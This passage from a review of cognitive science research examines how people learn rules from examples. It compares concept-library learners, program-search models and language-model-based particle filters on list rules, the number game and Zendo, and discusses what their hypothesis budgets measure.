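The first two curricula contain the same six examples, all of which stayed on the screen, but people were about six times as likely to state the true rule when the simple examples came first. In the construct curriculum, 79% of those who first worked out that one feature multiplies the length went on to find the whole rule. The 79% figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between curricula, because people who are good at such problems would tend to succeed at both stages.

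People who saw the harder examples first often got stuck. Their first guesses were long, and 89% were complicated, such as a separate rule for each example or a set of conditions comparing the numbers of stripes and spots. Half the people who began with such a guess kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simple examples.

### A growing library

Zhao and colleagues explain these results with a learner who keeps a library of useful concepts:

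1. The library starts with basic pieces, including the numbers of stripes, spots and segments, the numbers 0 to 3, and the operations of adding, subtracting and multiplying.
2. The learner combines pieces from the library into candidate rules and checks them against the examples.
3. She stores up to three rules that fit, along with their parts.
4. In the next round, she can use each stored item as a single piece.

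The more often an item is in the library, the more likely she is to use it again. If the library holds C items in total, N of them different, and item z occurs M times, then

P(reuse z) = (M − d) / (α + C)

P(build something new) = (α + N × d) / (α + C)

where α and d control how readily she builds something new. For example, let α be 1 and d be 0.2, and let the library hold ten items of four different kinds. If six of the ten are "stripes × length", she will reuse it 53% of the time and build something new 16% of the time. The complexity of a stored item makes no difference to the chance of reusing it.

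The researchers compared this learner with a version of the Rational Rules model, which builds rules from a fixed grammar. In that grammar, "stripes × length" has a prior of 1/432. The complete rule and an alternative, "stripes × (length − spots)", each have a prior of 1/31,104. If a learner could use "stripes × length" as easily as "spots", the prior of the complete rule would rise to about 1/432, but the prior of the alternative would stay almost the same.

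The combine curriculum tests this prediction because both rules fit all six of its examples. In the first two experiments, 26 of 106 people stated the original rule and only one stated the alternative. The fixed grammar gives the two rules equal weight, so it cannot explain the preference.

However, people might simply prefer to multiply first and subtract afterwards. The flip curriculum was meant to separate the two explanations. It first teaches "length − spots", so a person who reuses that piece should arrive at the alternative rule. Fewer people stated the original rule than in the combine curriculum, as the library account predicts, but few switched to the alternative. The published percentages imply that 11 of the 126 people stated the original rule and 5 the alternative. The article reports a highly significant preference for the original rule, but the test compares those 5 people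 with 40 who stated the original rule, 29 of whom had seen the combine curriculum. The difference between 11 and 5 could easily be due to chance. People's predictions did match the original rule more often (35% of the time) than the alternative (29%). Zhao and colleagues conclude that a preference for adding or subtracting at the end competes with the reuse of earlier concepts.

### Whether the order effect needs a limited search

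A stored concept changes the learner's prior, but a better prior alone does not explain why order mattered. An ideal learner who treated the order as uninformative would reach the same conclusion either way. The order effect suggests that people kept what they had found in the first stage and searched only a little further. In the best-fitting model, the learner searches for only two rounds per stage. Each round is about 400 times more likely to be shallow, adding very little structure to what is already in the library, than to go one level deeper.

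Zhao and colleagues compared the models by how well they predicted people's answers in a curriculum that had not been used to fit them. The best model was a library learner that sometimes processes the two sets of examples in reverse order, as people could by scrolling back. The forward-only library learner and the fixed grammar came next, and both predicted answers much better than models based on similarity or regression. The fixed grammar wrongly predicted that people in the deconstruct curriculum would usually find the true rule once they had seen all the examples, while the forward-only learner underestimated how often they would find it.

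The fixed-grammar model had no library and generated 100,000 rules, while the library learners searched very little, so its failure could be due to either the missing library or the much larger search. Zhao and colleagues let it build deeply nested rules because a shallow search without a library could never reach the true rule. This is an argument for the library, because many people succeeded, and a learner with neither a library nor a deep search would fail in every curriculum.

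But a person could also succeed by keeping one rule and editing it, as in the repair of causal models described earlier. If she started with "stripes × length", she would only need to subtract the spots, whereas if she started with a long list of conditions, she would have to change almost all of it. Editing would therefore produce the same advantage for the construct curriculum without a library, a possibility Zhao and colleagues did not test. A third stage could distinguish the two accounts by giving people a new problem in which "stripes × length" was useful again, after they had abandoned it for an unrelated rule. A learner with a library could retrieve it, but a learner who only edits her current rule would have to rediscover it.

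## Computer models limited to a small number of hypotheses

Zhao and colleagues' learners differed in both their search and their library. A cleaner comparison changes only the number of hypotheses a model may generate before it must answer. Researchers run the model with several limits on this number and look for the one at which its answers, especially its mistakes, are most like people's.

As with particle counts, the result depends on how good the model's guesses are. Suppose each hypothesis the model proposes has a probability q of being the right rule, independently of the others. After N proposals, the model has found the rule with probability

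1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If people find a rule half the time, a model can match their success rate with five proposals if each has about a 13% chance (q) of being correct, or with 500,000 if q is about 1.4 in a million. The number of proposals a model needs is therefore evidence about how many hypotheses people consider only if the model's guesses are about as good as theirs.

### Half a million steps or twenty

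Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, tested people on 250 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. An easy rule repeats every number, so that [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. A harder one returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. Each of 392 people attempted ten rules, with 11 trials per rule. On each trial, they typed the output they expected for a new list and then saw the correct one. Earlier examples stayed on the screen.

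The researchers tested their models on 100 of the rules. People were right on 52% of trials, ranging from 4% for the hardest rule to 87% for the easiest. A random guess would almost never be right. Most participants who described their background had never programmed.

Models that write programs usually build them from small pieces and improve them by small random changes. Rule and colleagues added high-level moves that rewrite a program using patterns in the examples. Their model can find the doubling rule in three moves:

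1. Store the examples as separate facts.
2. Split each fact into a first step and a remainder. The output for [1, 3, 9, 7] is 1, 1 followed by the output for [3, 9, 7], which is 3, 3 followed by the output for [9, 7], and so on.
3. Line up these steps and replace whatever differs between them with a variable. This leaves "write the first number twice, then do the same with the rest".

The harder rule takes only two moves, because it doesn't need the splitting step. Yet about half of the participants never learned it. The model's prior therefore takes into account both the moves and the program they produce:

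P(hypothesis) ∝ √(P(moves) × P(program))

A long program stays improbable under this prior even if a short series of moves leads to it, so the model needs more examples before it accepts the harder rule.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, this model learned the rules about as fast as people did. So did Fleet, a program that uses the random search from the Rational Rules model and has no high-level moves. When Rule and colleagues cut the search to 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while the new model still learned at least 84% as many as before. The new model did worse with 500, 50 or 20 steps, but its rate of learning stayed within the human range. That range is wide. After eight trials, at least one person had learned the rule in 99% of cases, but at least one person was still struggling in 98%.

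Rule and colleagues also used response times to estimate how many mental steps people could take. Three quarters of the responses took less than 29.5 seconds. That is enough time for about 3,000 to 6,000 steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each takes half a second to a second. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length of a step, and people presumably spent some of the time typing the list.

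The model's efficiency also depends on having the right moves. It found a suitable program in 97% of runs for rules that don't require repeating an operation along the list, but in only 34% for rules that do. It never answered correctly on some rules that most people find fairly easy, such as reversing a list or adding up its numbers. Rule and colleagues had chosen most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning their moves capture, so a broader set would probably have required more search or more moves.

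### Proposals in plain language

A language model can supply guesses without hand-built moves. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) applied this idea to the number game. Ellis gave the example numbers to OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on computer code, which generated descriptions of possible concepts, such as "powers of two". Codex then translated each description into a program, which Ellis ran on the numbers 1 to 100 to find those that fit the concept.

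The model then weights the distinct proposals by Bayes' rule. The likelihood has the same form as Navarro and colleagues' mixture of random and indifferent sampling, but it also gives a small probability to examples outside the concept, so an exception does not eliminate a rule. Like an ideal learner, the model averages the predictions of its hypotheses, but it includes only the short list of proposals.

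Ellis tried two priors. The first uses the probability that another language model assigns to the description. The second turns each description into 384 numerical features and learns from people's ratings how much weight to give each feature. With 50 to 100 proposals, the model fitted the average ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants reasonably well using the first prior and very closely using the second. Ellis always left out the rating he was predicting, but the model could still learn from ratings of other numbers after the same examples, so this is a fairly easy test.

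Good proposals were essential. When the language model generated concepts without seeing the examples, the same number of samples gave a poor fit. Ellis suggests, without having measured it, that each person might need only a couple of dozen samples, since 50 to 100 were enough for the average of eight people. The number per person could range from about 6 to 12, if the eight people's hypotheses never overlapped, to the full 50 to 100, if everyone thought of the same ones.

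Ellis also modelled the "wudsy" experiment, in which people learned logical concepts from sets of coloured shapes. GPT-4 made 100 proposals after each set, and the model with a fitted prior explained 81% of the variation in people's answers. A grammar-based model fitted slightly less well, even with a million search steps per set. But Ellis's model did badly when its prior wasn't fitted to people, because small differences in wording had too much influence on a concept's weight.

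Plain language also let the model represent concepts that the grammar could not. Ellis taught 16 new people two of these, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". People learned both quickly. The model, with its earlier prior, learned the first after two sets and the second after four, one set later than people did. Ellis acknowledges that the model doesn't explain how people come up with hypotheses and probably misses effects of the order of the examples.

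### Revising a short list after each example

Piriyakulkij and colleagues built their 2026 model to capture such effects. Each hypothesis consists of an English description, which determines the prior, and a Python program, which determines the likelihood.

The prior favours short descriptions, but its strength differs by task. For list rules, it is inversely proportional to length. For number concepts, it falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, with each extra word. For Zendo, it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of words. The prior therefore favours a three-word description over a six-word one by about 2 to 1 for lists, 20 to 1 for numbers and 4 to 1 for Zendo.

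For lists and numbers, the researchers calculated the likelihood by running the program on each example. Each example contributes a factor proportional to 1 − θ if the program gets it right and θ if it gets it wrong, where θ is the probability that an example is mislabelled. They set θ to 0.01 during the search and then fitted it to people's answers. This likelihood does not include the size principle, even in the number game.

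The model is a particle filter that uses GPT-4 to propose new hypotheses. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* describes the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. After the first example, the language model proposes a set of hypotheses.
2. When a new example arrives, the programs show which hypotheses explain the evidence badly.
3. The language model rewrites some of the worst hypotheses in light of the new example. Good ones stay as they are.
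4. The model weights and redraws the particles, as other particle filters do.

In one Zendo game, the model's hypothesis was "there must be a blue block". A scene with a blue block touching a green one then turned out to break the hidden rule, and the language model changed the hypothesis to "there must be a blue block touching a red block".

This model limits memory for hypotheses but not for evidence, since it checks each revised rule against every earlier example. Assuming perfect memory for evidence is reasonable for the list and Zendo tasks, in which people could look back at earlier examples, but not for the word-learning experiments.

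### Five proposals for a list rule

On the list rules, Piriyakulkij and colleagues allowed their model five new proposals per example. Its average accuracy on each of the 250 rules was much closer to people's than Rule and colleagues' model was with 500,000 search steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also compared learning curves for 100 rules, and their model was closest to people on 70 of them. The 500,000-step search and a version of the new model that processed all the examples at once were each closest on about half of the other 30. People's learning therefore seems to depend on revising earlier hypotheses, and not just on the total evidence.

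The gap between five and 500,000 is smaller than it looks. Five per example adds up to about 50 over ten examples. Rule and colleagues had already shown that their own search stayed within the human range with 20 steps per trial, but the new comparison used only the largest budget. They had also tested only 100 rules, all expressible in a small programming language, so the larger set put their model at a disadvantage.

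The two budgets are also measured in different units. A step in the older search is one change to a program, whereas a proposal from GPT-4 is a complete idea that a very large network produces after reading the examples. In Rule and colleagues' own tests, Codex wrote just one program per trial and learned about as many rules as a person at the 25th percentile. Much of the work of finding a rule evidently takes place inside the network and isn't counted in the budget.

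### Seventy particles for the number game

The model also reproduced the anchoring effects of placing 31 early or late among multiples of three, using 70 particles, or 20 for distracted people. It fitted people's answers better than Thaker and her colleagues' original particle filter did.

As in the earlier powers-of-two example, a small set of particles can lose a rule that a later example requires. Before the late 31 appears, "multiples of three" and "numbers between 20 and 40" both fit all the examples. The first is two words shorter, so it is 7.4 times as probable, and about 12% of the particles should hold the second. In a single round of drawing, the chance that no particle holds the second rule is 8% with 20 particles and about 1 in 7,000 with 70.

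The fitted value of θ matters too. If θ is 0.01, the single exception cuts the odds of "multiples of three" against its rival by a factor of 99, and an ideal learner would prefer "numbers between 20 and 40" by 13 to 1. If θ is above about 0.12, the same learner would keep "multiples of three". The order effect still requires some departure from the ideal, but a modeller has to determine how people treat exceptions before using anchoring to estimate how many hypotheses they hold.

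### When a larger budget fits Zendo worse

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared their model with the 30 people who played Zendo in Bramley and colleagues' study. As the model was allowed more hypotheses, its fit to people's accuracy first improved and then worsened. In the 2024 version, a language model generated hypotheses in batches of 15, and the researchers compared 1, 5 and 10 batches per scene. Five batches, or 75 hypotheses, fitted best.

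Piriyakulkij and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people have limited resources. If people were ideal learners and the model had the right prior and likelihood, more computation should bring the model closer to them. But the fit would also worsen if the prior or likelihood were wrong, because more computation would then bring the model closer to the wrong ideal. The result rules out the combination of unlimited search and this particular prior and likelihood, but it doesn't show which of these is wrong.

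Average accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. People classified an average of 5.26 of the eight test scenes correctly. The 2024 model scored 5.11 with 15 hypotheses per scene, 5.35 with 75 and 5.28 with 150. The score with 150 was closest to people's, although the difference between the scores with 75 and 150 is within the margin of error. Since using more hypotheses did not make the model much more accurate than people, it must have fitted worse because its errors fell on different rules or scenes from theirs.

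Allowing rules to be fuzzy had a much larger effect than the budget. Under a fuzzy rule, a scene that fits is positive only about 70% of the time, and one that doesn't fit is negative about 90% of the time. The real rules had no exceptions. The table compares fuzzy and exact versions of the 2024 model, which used 75 hypotheses per scene. The last column gives the average probability (a geometric mean) that each version assigned to people's 2,400 answers, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.

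| Version | Average score out of 8 | Log-likelihood of people's answers | Average probability of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, revised after each scene | 5.35 | −1,479 | 0.54 |
| Fuzzy rules, all scenes at once | 4.57 | −1,661 | 0.50 |
| Exact rules, revised after each scene | 6.55 | −5,210 | 0.11 |
| Exact rules, all scenes at once | 6.01 | −2,921 | 0.30 |
| Bramley and colleagues' best model | – | −1,539 | 0.53 |
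| Tossing a coin | 4.00 | −1,664 | 0.50 |

With exact rules, the model was better than people at the game but far too confident to predict people's answers. Switching to fuzzy rules lowered its score by 1.2 scenes, while changing the budget tenfold changed the score by at most about a quarter of a scene. The researchers used different noise levels for the two kinds of error partly because this made the model more humanlike. They also told the language model not to propose negative rules such as "there is no green block", because this made the model more humanlike and improved performance.

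Even the best version predicts individual answers only slightly better than a coin toss, partly because the model tests its own scenes and so doesn't use the evidence that any particular player saw. It predicts group patterns better. With fuzzy rules, it explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy across the ten rules, when scenes that followed a rule were counted separately from those that broke it.

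The model needs several hypotheses to choose scenes, because it picks the scene that should best separate the rules it currently holds. In the 2024 version with fuzzy rules, this method scored 5.35, compared with 5.03 for random scenes and 4.52 when the language model chose a scene itself. People might benefit from holding several rules in the same way, but the comparison doesn't show that they do.

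### What the budgets measure

If budgets measured a general human capacity, similar numbers should appear across tasks.

| Task | Model | Budget | What the budget counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List rules | Rule and colleagues | 20 to 5,000 per trial | Changes to a program |
| List rules | Piriyakulkij and colleagues | 5 per example | New hypotheses from GPT-4 |
| Number game, average ratings | Ellis | 50 to 100 per set of examples | Descriptions from Codex |
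| "Wudsy" concepts | Ellis | 100 per set of objects | Descriptions from GPT-4 |
| Number game, anchoring | Piriyakulkij and colleagues | 70, or 20 under distraction | Hypotheses held at once |
| Zendo | 2024 version | 75 per scene | Hypotheses from GPT-4 |

The numbers range from five to several thousand, and they are counts of different things. Some tasks may need more hypotheses than others, but the proposers, priors and noise levels also changed from task to task. Most of the comparisons also used group averages, and fitting an average can require more hypotheses than any one person considers.

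Five proposals from GPT-4 are therefore not equivalent to five human hypotheses, because the network has learned from an enormous amount of human writing which rules people find worth mentioning. Its training data may also have included the list rules, which are public. Rule and colleagues checked for this problem with Codex by making up new examples, and its performance hardly changed. But even a network trained without the rules would start with knowledge that a person acquires in some other way.

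Earlier grammar-based models that fitted people well usually needed thousands or millions of steps, which made it hard to see how a person could do the same. Models limited to a few hypotheses show that a reasoner with good proposals can reach human accuracy on many of the same tasks. Much of what needs explaining is therefore where the proposals come from, rather than how the search works.

Researchers could test that source directly by comparing the language model's proposals with participants' written guesses at the rules in the list and Zendo experiments. They could also vary how long people have to answer. If the budget represents how long people search, a smaller budget should fit the answers of hurried people better without any change to the prior, the proposer or the noise.

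### A puzzle solver based on the same account

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used this account of human induction, including its claims that people use few hypotheses and abstract ones, to design a program that solves abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids and asks for the transformation that links them. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English, reduced them to eight, and turned each into eight Python programs, which the system tested on the examples and revised. The English hypotheses are "abstract" only in being less detailed than code, whereas an overhypothesis concerns what kinds of rules to expect across many problems. The system solved 30% of 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), compared with 17% when GPT-4 answered directly, and 69% of 100 list rules, compared with 31%. Those scores are now out of date. *ARC Prize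 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in December 2026 scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of a later version, ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Writing and testing programs still works well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of agents that does this and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, and attributes such results to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.
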